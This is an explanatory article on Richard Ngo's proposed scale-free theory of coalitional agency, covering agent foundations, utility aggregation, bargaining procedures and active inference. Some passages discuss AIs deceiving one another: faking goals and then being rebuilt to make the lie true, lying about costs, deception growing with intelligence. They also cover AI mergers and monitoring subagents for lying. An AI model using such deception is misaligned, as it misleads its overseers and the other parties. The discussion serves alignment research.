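# Richard Ngo's scale-free theory of intelligent agency

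## From doubt about agent foundations to a theory of agency

The scale-free theory of intelligent agency is a research proposal that Richard Ngo set out on 21 March 2025 in an online essay, "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency". In this literature, an agent is anything that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a sufficiently capable AI system. Ngo proposes that every agent is a coalition of subagents, which are parts with roughly consistent beliefs and goals of their own. Subagents cooperate and compete with one another, and each is itself a coalition of smaller subagents. He calls this view coalitional agency. A theory of it would be scale-free if it held for an agent's parts, the agent itself and groups of agents. The same mathematics would then cover a person's inner conflict over a diet and a treaty between two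 states. Ngo argued that such a theory probably exists and suggested where to look for it, but he did not claim to have one.

Ngo has worked on AI safety since 2018, including at Google DeepMind and, from 2021, at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He also designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course through which many people entered the field. For several of those years, he doubted that anyone would find the kind of theory he now wants.

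### The field he doubted

Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical theories of what agents are and how they should reason and decide. Much of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Altair explained in *Agent foundations* (2025) that researchers in the field study something in the real world but use mathematics almost entirely, and he finds it hard even to imagine an experiment that would bear on his work. His model is the theory of computation, which mathematicians largely worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. The practical motive is that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet met, while people who build AI cannot, a gap Gillen describes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

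The field inherited its standard picture of an ideal agent from economics and decision theory. An expected utility maximiser has probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function for its goals, that is, a number for how good each possible outcome would be. For each action *a* it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

summing over the outcomes *o*, and it takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and someone values staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 8, and getting wet at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. Taking it scores 8 whatever the weather, so the maximiser takes it. The picture owes much of its authority to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s: an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximising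 the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks some of these conditions can also fall victim to a "money pump", a series of trades each of which it accepts and which together leave it poorer for nothing.

This leaves open where the probabilities come from. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, answers this for an agent with unlimited computation. AIXI starts with every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. It drops the programs that conflict with its observations so far, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. No computer can run this procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an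 output. AIXI therefore describes a limit that real systems might at best approach. Researchers still disagree about whether that limit teaches anything about real systems (Cole Wyeth is among those who defend AIXI), and Ngo's doubts began with this question.

### Momentum and fitness

In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness, two other properties that scientists use to describe and predict things. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biology makes little sense without the concept of fitness, but there is no equation that lets biologists express a particular animal's fitness in terms of a few simpler traits. Ngo thought this wasn't just due to present ignorance, because fitness depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings, and a full account would have to describe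 them all.

Ngo called the mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He wrote that people with this mindset find it natural to think that a simple and powerful theoretical framework describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, that there is an objectively right degree of belief to hold on given evidence even for a reasoner with limited computation, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even where nobody can point to harm from them. He did not count AIXI as the simple framework, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology: a biologist cannot learn how a cell works from the laws of physics alone, even if those laws govern every cell.

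Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. He admitted that the essay explained this position more than it defended it, but he did point out that intelligence is messy in humans and animals, and also in neural networks, the nearest artificial copy. He also considered an objection. Human intelligence copes with many domains for which evolution never prepared it, as one would expect if it rested on some general principle. He replied that an animal can likewise thrive in a new environment without its fitness becoming any easier to write down. This reply shows that adaptability doesn't have to come from a general principle, but it doesn't show that there is no such principle, so his position still rested largely on intuition.

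Villiam, a reader of the essay, objected with an analogy from astronomy. One group insists that planets move by a simple rule and wrongly guesses circles. Another insists that nature is too complicated for rules. Villiam argued that the people who eventually find the ellipses will be successors of the first group, since the second has no reason to keep looking. Ngo agreed about the planets but denied that the point carried over. He said that sociologists who want to know what makes people happy, or investors who want to know which start-ups succeed, can make progress by experiment and observation, while people looking for elegant equations spend years on simplifications that nobody has justified. He added that turning to physics when thinking about intelligence was itself a good example of the mindset he was describing.

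### What the dispute was about

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, objected to the word "realism" in a review of the essay, because a critic could agree that intelligence has no neat equation and still want a theory of it. He said his own view was closer to "rationality is like fitness". Fitness is an imprecise concept, but evolutionary theory is built on it and biologists are glad to have that theory, so students of intelligence might reasonably want a counterpart. Another commenter replied that only the precise mathematics of natural selection and genes had made evolutionary theory so useful, and that a qualitative understanding of what makes animals fit had changed little in ordinary life.

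Ngo's reply to Demski distinguished understanding how a thing functions from understanding what it is. Early students of electricity learned how voltage, current and resistance vary together without knowing what electricity was. Knowing that it is a flow of electrons lets one deal with cases that the earlier laws leave puzzling. Ngo had thought MIRI was seeking the first kind of knowledge about intelligence and now saw that it was seeking the second. He accepted that aim but objected to the method of analysing what happens as intelligence grows without bound. He counted AIXI, decision theory and a MIRI result known as logical induction as examples of this method. He doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by working out the mathematics of organisms that live forever or have unlimited offspring. He considered fitness a meaningful concept, but "perfect fitness" seemed meaningless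 to him, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality.

In 2020 he added a note at the top of the essay that restates the disagreement as one about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people worry about. This is a narrower question than whether intelligence is "real" or has an equation. Someone who answers "very little" can still hope for a mathematical theory of limited minds.

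Demski thought Ngo had misclassified logical induction. In Demski's view, its main achievement was to make rationality *more* bounded by dropping the old assumption that a reasoner immediately knows everything that follows from its beliefs. He wrote that agent foundations had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to "drag it down to Earth". Ngo answered that this effort would not get far if the starting point was incoherent. Five years later, Ngo came to agree with part of Demski's view of logical induction.

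### From a list of traits to a coalition

In 2020 Ngo was still looking for an account of agency, though not a mathematical one. In *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), he judged that expected utility maximisation was not enough to explain what it means for a system to pursue goals. He instead described agency in terms of six abilities that a system can have to varying degrees: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their results), scale, coherence and flexibility. One might describe fitness in the same way, by naming the traits that contribute to it.

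The following year he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would by default be lethal. They argued partly over whether great capability has to come with dangerous agency. Alexander (2022) recounts in *Practically-a-book review* that Ngo suggested developers might build AI systems that reason about hypothetical plans without pursuing goals themselves, and that Yudkowsky doubted the distinction would hold. Ngo also held that deep learning would move gradually from memorising patterns to sophisticated models of the world, much as animals range gradually from less to more intelligent. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* he conceded that this position deserved somewhat less credit because he had reached it after the fact. He had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before OpenAI's GPT language models appeared, and the success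 of large, untidy networks moved him away from it.

Ngo's first clear move towards a formal theory is *Coalitional agency*, which he had posted by August 2024. It starts from the question of what happens to an AI's goals as the AI becomes more intelligent. Earlier in the same series, Ngo had argued that the goals would grow steadily more systematic until the AI cared only about making as many copies as possible of some simple pattern. He calls such an agent a squiggle-maximiser. An agent has reason to resist this change, because once its goals have changed it will not want to change them back. But it cannot keep its goals entirely fixed, because they depend on concepts that change as it learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven, and who then realises that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps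 into avoiding torment while alive. To keep it unchanged, they would have to base their decisions on increasingly convoluted suppositions about a world in which God did exist.

To describe the compromise between preserving goals and making them more systematic, Ngo treated each goal as a subagent that understands its situation and tries to preserve itself. The desire to systematize the goals is another subagent, which bargains with the rest. Outside incentives affect each subagent's bargaining position but don't determine the result. On these assumptions, a subagent that gained influence early can keep it long after others have become more intelligent, as a childhood ambition may continue to shape an adult's life. The weakness of this account is that nothing outside the agent forces a later, more intelligent self to keep promises an earlier self made, perhaps by mistake. Ngo's tentative answer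 was that a self that breaks its predecessor's commitments gives its successor no reason to keep the ones it makes. He listed whether this is enough among the main questions his research should settle.

He also wanted to formalise the idea and use it to make predictions. He hoped coalitional agents would turn out to be the most natural kind of agent, with squiggle-maximisers a special case that arises when the bargaining breaks down badly. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI mathematician, strongly influenced him. Garrabrant had argued that agents who strike a bargain need not then act as one expected utility maximiser. Ngo wrote that he had no "great sense of how to" carry out the programme.

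*Why I'm not a Bayesian*, from the same year, shows the same mixture of hope and doubt. In it Ngo argued against the view that an ideal reasoner gives every proposition a probability of being true and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. He objected that most propositions are true in some senses and false in others, and that people who think well about hard subjects think with whole models. For example, it is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere is equally far from its centre, but together these claims imply that there are no mountains. He also argued that, since one bit of evidence halves the space of possibilities, physicists would have found a theory of quantum gravity long ago if every doctoral student in fundamental physics had contributed even one usable bit towards it. Most of their work goes into building models in the first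 place, and Bayes' rule is almost no help with that.

Ngo was still suspicious of idealised limits in this post. Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that predicts, seemed to him so remote from anything a realistic agent could do that he preferred not to call it idealised thinking. But he concluded by treating Bayesianism as a special case, valid where someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true. He then asked whether mathematicians, having formalised the special case so well, could also formalise the general one. In 2018 he had expected the answer to such questions to be no. By 2024 he was planning a follow-up with his own attempts at a formalisation, although he admitted that he could not yet define his degrees of truth even in principle.

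Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024. His manager, Miles Brundage, had left a month earlier, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. In a message quoted by Transformer, Ngo told colleagues that events of the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would do good in the long term, and that he planned to do "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment. He published his essay on a scale-free theory four months later. He has since said that he would be working on the theory even if he expected nothing from the applications he has in mind, such as monitoring the subagents inside an AI system for signs that it is lying.

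### Ngo's account of the change

In a comment on the March 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott recalled Ngo saying a couple of years earlier that agent foundations was in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course only as a compromise, since Ngo did not think it was a useful direction. MacDermott asked him what had changed.

Ngo replied that working out the ideas in the essay had changed his mind. He had previously judged the field by what it said about agents with infinite computation, a setting he still thought not very relevant. He now valued it as the study of idealised interactions among many agents. Some of its best work, including logical induction, had been about both, but he had only looked at the first. He had also learned how thoroughly concepts can break down and re-form, which he thought was hard to appreciate without experiencing it. He was glad that the old compromise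 had limited the damage from his mistake, though he guessed that one week of agent foundations in a course had made little difference.

Logical induction is an example of what he meant. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published it in 2016 as a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works as a market in which simple programs trade statements that pay out if they turn out to be true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices come to obey the laws of probability only in the limit of unbounded time, which is the aspect Ngo had seen when he grouped the result with AIXI. But at every moment before that, the market is a group of limited traders who together produce more reasonable beliefs than any one of them holds. This second aspect is the more interesting one to someone who thinks that minds are coalitions.

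His strongest statement came later, in a comment written between mid-September and mid-October 2025 under Altair's post, where an anonymous critic of agent foundations had quoted Ngo's old reply about planets and sociologists to support their criticism. Ngo wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" over the last few years and that he now endorsed something very close to what he had once called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to know exactly how close. When someone asked for a write-up of the change, he had none and linked to the nearest thing he had. Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that in 2026 he accepted a post in agent foundations at Resolution, an alignment research organisation, and that Resolution then withdrew the offer over his public political statements. He says Resolution had attracted him partly because it took the idea of deep, principled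 theories of intelligence seriously.

### How far he moved

"Dramatically" overstates some of it. Ngo's answer to MacDermott had not changed on the question he made central in 2020, how much the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals. His view of minds has not reversed either. The 2018 essay grew out of an argument about morality in which a friend insisted that a greatly scaled-up Ngo could not go on living with contradictory preferences. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular like humans are", so much so that talk of its "beliefs" would be a very rough approximation. Coalitional agency describes an agent made of parts that disagree. He could hold the new view and still reject several of the ideas on his 2018 list, including the idea that contradictions are intolerable.

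Ngo's main change of mind was about mathematics. In 2018 he already thought that intelligent agents might be collections of semi-independent parts, and he took this as a reason to expect no tidy theory of them. Now he expects the theory to be about those parts and how they interact. He had told Villiam that intelligence belonged with sociology and the study of start-ups, fields for which physics is a poor guide. In the 2025 comment he still grouped intelligence with sociology, but he wrote that sociology and ethics should be treated "much more like we treat physics", and he named game theory as a central example of the study he had in mind.

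None of this is much evidence that his current view is right. Devising the ideas changed his mind, and they were still informal in March 2025. His 2018 objection, that people who love elegant equations can spend years on simplifications nobody has justified, applies to a theory of coalitions as much as it did to AIXI. Idealised bargaining among subagents could turn out to be as far from real minds as infinite computation is.

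## Why a coalition may not act as a single utility maximiser

In his essay, Ngo approaches coalitional agency in two ways. He starts the first by asking what several expected utility maximisers would pursue if they merged into one agent, a question economists had already answered.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer in 1955. Suppose Alice and Bob each maximise expected utility, and so does the agent they merge into. Suppose also that the merged agent respects their agreement: where both are indifferent between two gambles, it is indifferent too, and where one of them prefers a gamble and the other doesn't mind, it prefers that gamble. Harsanyi proved that it must then maximise a weighted average of their utilities,

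U = *w* × U(Alice) + (1 − *w*) × U(Bob),

for some fixed weight *w* between 0 and 1.

A graph shows why the merged agent must value gambles by a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Each gamble is a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. If two gambles share a point, Alice and Bob are both indifferent between them, so the merged agent must value them equally. Its valuation can therefore depend only on where a point lies. A fair coin toss between two gambles lies halfway between them on the graph, and an expected utility maximiser values it at the average of the two. Other odds work the same way. Only a weighted sum, give or take a constant, has this property everywhere on the graph.

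Harsanyi offered the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had not connected its utilities with anyone's well-being. Greaves defends him against this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Ngo doesn't have to take a side, since he only needs to predict how a merged agent would choose.

### Ten cakes

Ngo objects that weighted averages of their utilities leave Alice and Bob too few options. In his example, each has utility linear in cake, so a tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If there are ten cakes and Alice's weight is 0.6, giving her all ten scores 6, an even split scores 5, and giving Bob all ten scores 4. Alice gets every cake whenever her weight is above one half, and Bob gets every cake whenever it is below. At exactly one half, every division scores 5 and the merged agent has no preference.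 Ngo considers this agent extremely fragile, because the smallest outside incentive would get it to give everything to one side.

The result depends on utility being linear in cakes. Suppose instead that each party's utility is the square root of the number of cakes it gets, so that each extra cake adds less. With equal weights, an even split scores (√5 + √5)/2, about 2.24, and giving either party everything scores about 1.58, so the merged agent splits the cakes five and five. Raising Alice's weight to 0.6 moves the division only to about 6.9 cakes for Alice and 3.1 for the other party.

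In *Total utilitarianism is fine*, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science at Warwick, argues that people find the even split natural in examples like Ngo's because they are used to diminishing returns and apply that intuition to imaginary agents whose returns don't diminish. An agent with linear utility is as happy with a coin toss for ten cakes as with five for certain. If Alice and Bob care about a fair outcome, the example gives them the wrong utility functions. This seems right about the cakes, but it doesn't address Ngo's further point that Alice and Bob must fix the weight before they know what choices the merged agent will face.

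### Coin tosses and the independence axiom

Alice and Bob might toss a coin to decide which of them the merged agent will serve. But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because it values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. One reader offered a counterexample in which someone whose utility is the square of their money prefers an even chance of $0 or $2, with an average utility of 2, to a certain $1, with a utility of 1. Ngo answered that this person would still prefer a certain $2 to the gamble.

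The independence axiom is one of the consistency conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C is. An agent that is indifferent between A and B therefore can't prefer a coin toss between them to either outcome. A merged agent that doesn't mind who gets the cakes but insists on a fair toss violates the axiom.

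Scott Garrabrant, whose work on bargaining had already influenced Ngo, rejects the axiom for this kind of reason. Ngo reports him as arguing that rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness because they once agreed to it, or even because they would have agreed to it. One rule that works this way multiplies the members' expected utilities together. With linear utilities, giving Alice all ten cakes scores 10 × 0 = 0, while a fair coin toss for them gives each party an expected five cakes and scores 5 × 5 = 25. But if Alice wins the toss, handing over the cakes scores 0 again and a fresh toss scores 25, so an agent that looked only at its present prospects would keep tossing forever. To stop, it has to treat the first toss as binding, which requires the kind of prior agreement Garrabrant describes.

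Sudhir objects that multiplying utilities makes the merged agent more cautious than either of its members. This is true if the agent multiplies Alice's and Bob's utilities in each outcome of the coin toss and then averages the products. The toss then scores 0 and the even split 25, although Alice and Bob like the two equally. The rule above multiplies *expected* utilities, which gives both options 25 and matches Alice and Bob's indifference. It avoids Sudhir's objection but violates the independence axiom.

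### Costs, lies and broken deals

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the cake example failed to take linear utility seriously. Suppose the merged agent has a budget of 10. A cake costs 1 to provide for one party and 2 for the other, and at the time of the merger each party is equally likely to turn out to be the cheaper one. An agent that weights them equally is no longer indifferent and spends the whole budget on the cheaper party. That party gets ten cakes and the other gets none, so each expects five. If they had agreed to split the budget evenly, each would expect only 3.75, the average of five cakes at the low cost and two and a half at the high one. Both do better in expectation by accepting the lopsided outcome in advance, and if they start out unequal they can negotiate over the weights.

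Ngo accepted all of this and said he had phrased the example lazily. He was concerned about how quickly such a deal fails when the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. If Alice is the expensive party but convinces the merged agent that she is the cheap one, she gets five cakes instead of none. If she can't lie, she can still take back half the budget and get two and a half. Ngo thinks these problems count as messy details in standard theory, but he takes them as hints that the theory has left something out. He rewrote the passage to say that the loser of a coin toss has a strong incentive to renege, and that merging is very risky for parties who can't consider every possibility beforehand.

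In the same comment, Greenblatt said he was more sympathetic to objections based on imperfect information or on agents' changing concepts. He and Ngo disagreed less than the example suggests, because Greenblatt's arithmetic holds when the parties can see each other's costs and enforce a bargain, and Ngo is interested in cases where they can't.

### The Pareto frontier

The commenter cousin_it argued more generally for utility maximisers. Two AIs that merge will want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing, because from anywhere else they could switch to a merger that both prefer. They have to bargain over which point on the frontier to choose, but they can reach any of them by building an expected utility maximiser with suitable weights, or by tossing a coin to choose between two such maximisers.

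Because Alice and Bob can gamble between any two outcomes, the region of utilities they can reach has no dents in its edge. A straight line can therefore touch any point on that edge without cutting into the region, and the line's slope gives the weights on their two utilities. With square-root utilities, the edge is curved, the line touches it at a single point, and the merged agent aims for that point. With linear utilities, the edge is a straight line from ten cakes for Alice to ten for Bob, so one set of weights fits every point on it. Sudhir asked why the parties wouldn't adopt those weights. Cousin_it replied that a bargainer is not indifferent between getting everything and getting nothing, so the two would settle on a particular point and use a coin with the right odds to reach it. He expected realistic preferences to produce a curved edge, in which case the parties wouldn't need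 a coin.

Ngo doesn't dispute the geometry, but he asks how two existing agents would form a single utility maximiser, using marriage as an example. If each partner is responsible for some of the decisions, some of their choices will clash, which puts the couple off the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one partner a dictator who takes full account of the other's wishes. But once in power, the dictator would have no incentive to keep doing so, so the other partner will refuse. Ngo thinks countries accept the waste of democratic competition for the same reason. He considers only mergers that the parties can assemble by consulting the agents that already exist, and he concludes that in this setting rationality has to mean something other than Pareto optimality.

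That conclusion is stronger than he needs. Alice and Bob would still want the best arrangement they can set up, and if they can choose between arrangements by tossing coins, cousin_it's geometry applies to this smaller set. Their choice of arrangement then maximises a weighted sum. The arrangement itself need not do so when it runs, because it will sometimes produce a worse result than they could have reached with information or trust they didn't have.

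Another critic suggested that such a coalition is unstable, since its members could always pick a leader at random and become an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the frontier. If two parties with square-root utilities share ten cakes, a random leader who keeps everything gives each party an expected utility of 1.58, against 2.24 from an even split. With linear utilities there is no loss. He granted that countries often fall into dictatorship, but he thinks they tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. The later post *distributed vs centralized agents* describes how a group can coordinate without a leader if its members each hold "procedural values" such as honesty. Such values would at least let people who hate a dictator but can't act together learn how widely others share the feeling.

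### Building a successor together

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about cooperation between AIs since the 2000s, thought AIs could merge without trusting a dictator. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post from 2008, Dai imagined two AIs building a third that would maximise a weighted average of their utilities, and giving it everything they owned. They would need to check the new AI only once, during its construction, whereas trading partners have to monitor each other indefinitely. Dai thought any society of AIs might merge into a single one for this reason, and returned to the subject of coordination in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019).

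In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) pointed out that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into a rational AI yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and concluded that the definition of rationality needed widening. Ngo made much the same claim more than sixteen years later.

In the comments on Ngo's essay, Dai described "secure joint construction", an idea Dai credits to Tim Freeman. To prove to entity B that it runs certain source code, entity A agrees to be replaced by a new entity, A′, which the two build together while monitoring each other's work. A then shuts down and gives A′ all its resources. Ngo had two objections. First, the method helps only if the source code contains an explicit utility function that can be averaged with another, and an uninterpretable neural network has none. Second, it doesn't stop a party from making a lie come true. A might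 falsely claim that it gets very angry without cake, then agree to be rebuilt as an agent that does. The new agent has a stronger claim on the cake, and the construction process has certified it.

Dai answered that the parties could infer each other's original goals from historical records and simulations and bargain on that basis, and that a superintelligence could probably guess another's goals well. Ngo doubted this, because as AIs become more intelligent, they get better at deception as well as at detecting it. An AI's behaviour from when it was less intelligent wouldn't resolve the doubt either, since a sincere change of goals can look the same as better deception. He added that if the parties could read each other's goals, they wouldn't need joint construction.

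Another reply was that AIs might learn to reveal their internals to each other verifiably, on condition that the other does the same. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, so that if a flock of geese set off the radar, a spy could report that no attack was under way. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* contains a theorem that supports this reply. In the games it covers, players can commit to revealing private information only if others cooperate, and can punish a player who deviates without revealing any information to that player. They can then reach every efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as refusing, including outcomes that honesty problems would otherwise rule out. Ngo's case against the merged maximiser therefore depends on agents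 being unable to verify each other's internals. That is a fair description of people and present neural networks, but it may not always be true of minds.

Dai also worried that easy mergers would push other agents, including humans, to turn themselves into utility maximisers before they understood what their utility functions should be. Ngo at first thought agents with explicit utility functions would be too uncompetitive for this to matter, but examples changed his mind. Companies come close to having one explicit goal, shareholder value, and they merge easily. Royal marriages could unite Spain because they reduced the complex interests of whole countries to the interests of two families. Ngo concluded that merging is easy because of goals that others can easily understand, more than because of utility maximisation. He was looking for a way to make merging easy without simplifying anyone's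 goals.

### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo proposes that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty will agree on a procedure for making decisions rather than on the outcomes. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. Maximising a weighted average of the participants' utilities is not incentive-compatible if the only way to learn those utilities is to ask.

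Ngo's model is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If Alice values the two pieces equally, she gets half the cake's value to her whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half its value to him. Neither has to report a utility function or trust the other. The procedure isn't perfectly incentive-compatible, though. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob cares only for chocolate. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice keeps nearly three quarters of the cake by her own valuation. Bob is still guaranteed at least half by his, even though Alice gains by not cutting honestly.

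Ngo doesn't expect such neat solutions for every problem, and he lists some cruder procedures. Each subagent could have sole charge of one type of decision, or a lottery could pick who decides. The subagents could vote between two options, or one of them could choose which other to delegate to. All of these procedures give a member a kind of control that carries over to problems nobody foresaw during the bargaining. A bargain over outcomes would have to specify what to do in each possible situation, and twenty relevant yes-or-no facts are enough to produce more than a million situations.

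How the members would choose among procedures is much less clear. Ngo suggests that standard bargaining theory should apply in principle. The Nash solution, for example, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. He doesn't know whether any class of procedures makes that option easy to find. He sees a possible lead in another bargaining solution, ROSE, which also gives up the independence axiom, and would like to follow it up.

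### The revelation principle

Sudhir agrees with Ngo that agency arises from coalitions, but he considers the claim about incentive compatibility close to empty because of the revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design. For example, two bidders might compete in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, each knowing only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each does best to bid half of what the item is worth to them. If a machine instead asks for their true valuations and submits half of each, the bidders do best to answer honestly, and the result is the same. One can make any procedure incentive-compatible in this way by treating the participants' strategies as part of it, so incentive compatibility doesn't distinguish coalitions from anything else.

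He is right that it doesn't mark off a special class of procedures, but it does limit what procedures can achieve. The encyclopaedia entry *Revelation principle* concludes that if no honest procedure produces some outcome, no procedure does. Suppose Alice and Bob want a cake to go to whichever of them wants it more, with nothing given in return, but each alone knows whether they want it a little or a lot. Each will act as if they want it a lot, so no procedure can reliably give the cake to the one who wants it more. The part of Ngo's claim that survives is that a coalition whose members have private information often can't achieve the results that a merged utility maximiser would.

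Sudhir thinks Ngo confuses a target with the means of reaching it, since nobody who recommends maximising a weighted sum of utilities proposes to do it by asking people to report them. His example is a market, which reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome among selfish traders if competition is perfect, transactions cost nothing and no trader has hidden information. Sudhir counts a group as an agent to the extent that its results come close to this, so friction makes it less of one. The example shows that a group can reach such an outcome without a dictator, but under conditions that Ngo thinks real coalitions lack.

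How much this matters may depend on how many decisions a coalition makes. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that the efficiency lost by keeping people honest becomes negligible when they face many independent copies of the same problem. Their method limits how often each participant can make each claim. If two people share a car for a hundred days and each urgently needs it on about half of them, each may claim urgent need exactly fifty times, and does best to save the claims for days when it is true. This supports Ngo's preference for procedures that cover many future choices. It also supports cousin_it's position, because a coalition that loses almost nothing to dishonesty ends up almost on the frontier, where it is hard to tell from a utility maximiser. However, the proof requires repeated problems of a known kind, and Ngo's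 argument is mainly about problems the members didn't foresee.

Ngo compares the procedure he favours with three other things that merging agents could agree on:

| What the agents agree on | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy, with an action for every situation | Reaches the Pareto frontier | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| A merged expected utility maximiser | Obeys the axioms of expected utility theory | Inflexible, and the members may have no way to build it |
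| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the members can build it | Breaks down when members act strategically; hard to reason about |
| An incentive-compatible decision procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design or to reason about |

Ngo uses "hard to reason about" to contrast voting and cake-cutting rules, which have no beliefs or goals of their own, with an expected utility maximiser, which is easy to summarise because it does whatever its beliefs imply is best for its goals. A theory that stopped at such rules would fail to describe agency. Ngo thinks that more elaborate procedures, built from markets, auctions and votes, could give the coalition as a whole something that could be called beliefs and goals.

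## How subagents could agree on beliefs, actions and values

Ngo's second route to coalitional agency starts with a single agent. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goals are predictions an agent holds so firmly that it acts to make them true. Ngo asks how the theory would have to change if different parts of the agent made conflicting predictions and each tried to make its own come true. He proposes a market to settle beliefs, an auction to choose plans and a vote to settle values.

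### Goals as predictions

In predictive coding, the brain is a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below it, the lowest predicts the signals from the senses, and only the errors travel upwards. This largely reverses the one-way process that cognitive scientists long pictured, in which light hits the eye and the brain turns the signal into more and more abstract descriptions. The bottom layers might represent points of light, the next ones lines and shapes, then dogs and cats, then animals in general. Ngo's example is a picture of a dog that looks like meaningless blotches until someone tells the viewer that there is something in it. That expectation keeps passing down to the layers that detect shapes until they find the dog, after which the viewer can't stop seeing it.

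Active inference extends this process to movement. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, gave Filan an example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose someone predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but their hand is empty. They can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. To pick it up, the brain infers the most likely position of the muscles when the hand is holding a cup, and lower layers fill in the details, down to individual fibres. This only works if the prediction persists while the hand is still empty. In Kulveit's account, evolution fixed a few predictions, such as one about body temperature that doesn't update however cold the body gets. People learn others on top of these. For example, someone who has learned to expect to wear a sweater outdoors in cold weather will pick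 one up at the door.

Kulveit considers predictive coding fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but they still dispute its extension to action. He compares the state of the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were unsure which formulations were equivalent. A reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that if a goal is just a stubborn prediction, many biases and addictions count as goals, including ones a person would rather not have.

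Active inference includes expected utility maximisation as a special case. The agent's goals are a probability distribution *p* over outcomes, with high probabilities for the outcomes it wants. If we define each outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability, U(*o*) = ln *p*(*o*), and ignore the value of gathering information, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Conversely, making *p*(*o*) proportional to exp(U(*o*)) turns utilities into a distribution.

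In the earlier umbrella example, staying dry with free hands was worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 8 and getting wet 0. The matching distribution gives these outcomes about 88 per cent, 12 per cent and 0.004 per cent. These percentages represent the agent's preferences, and the chance of rain is still 30 per cent. The logarithms of the three percentages are −0.13, −2.13 and −10.13, so leaving the umbrella at home scores −3.13 and taking it scores −2.13. Both scores are 10.13 below the original 7 and 8, so the agent still takes the umbrella.

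### Conflict inside one agent

Ngo admires active inference but knows of no way to use it to describe goals within one agent playing games and bargaining with one another. Economists can describe utility maximisers doing both with expected utility theory. He says his understanding of active inference is incomplete, but he thinks this gap matters because the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal. A goal that could learn from experience would learn to avoid or win such conflicts, as seems to happen in people. If an agent's parts only cooperated while the agent itself competed with others, different rules would also apply inside and outside the agent, so the theory could not be scale-free.

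Readers disagreed about how large this gap is. One argued that predictive coding describes perception well but not the choice of goals, and that neuroscience suggests subagents argue for different plans, forming and breaking alliances like political parties. Another replied that competing plans are compatible with predictive coding and may follow directly from it. Even so, someone would have to work out which rules keep the competition from doing damage.

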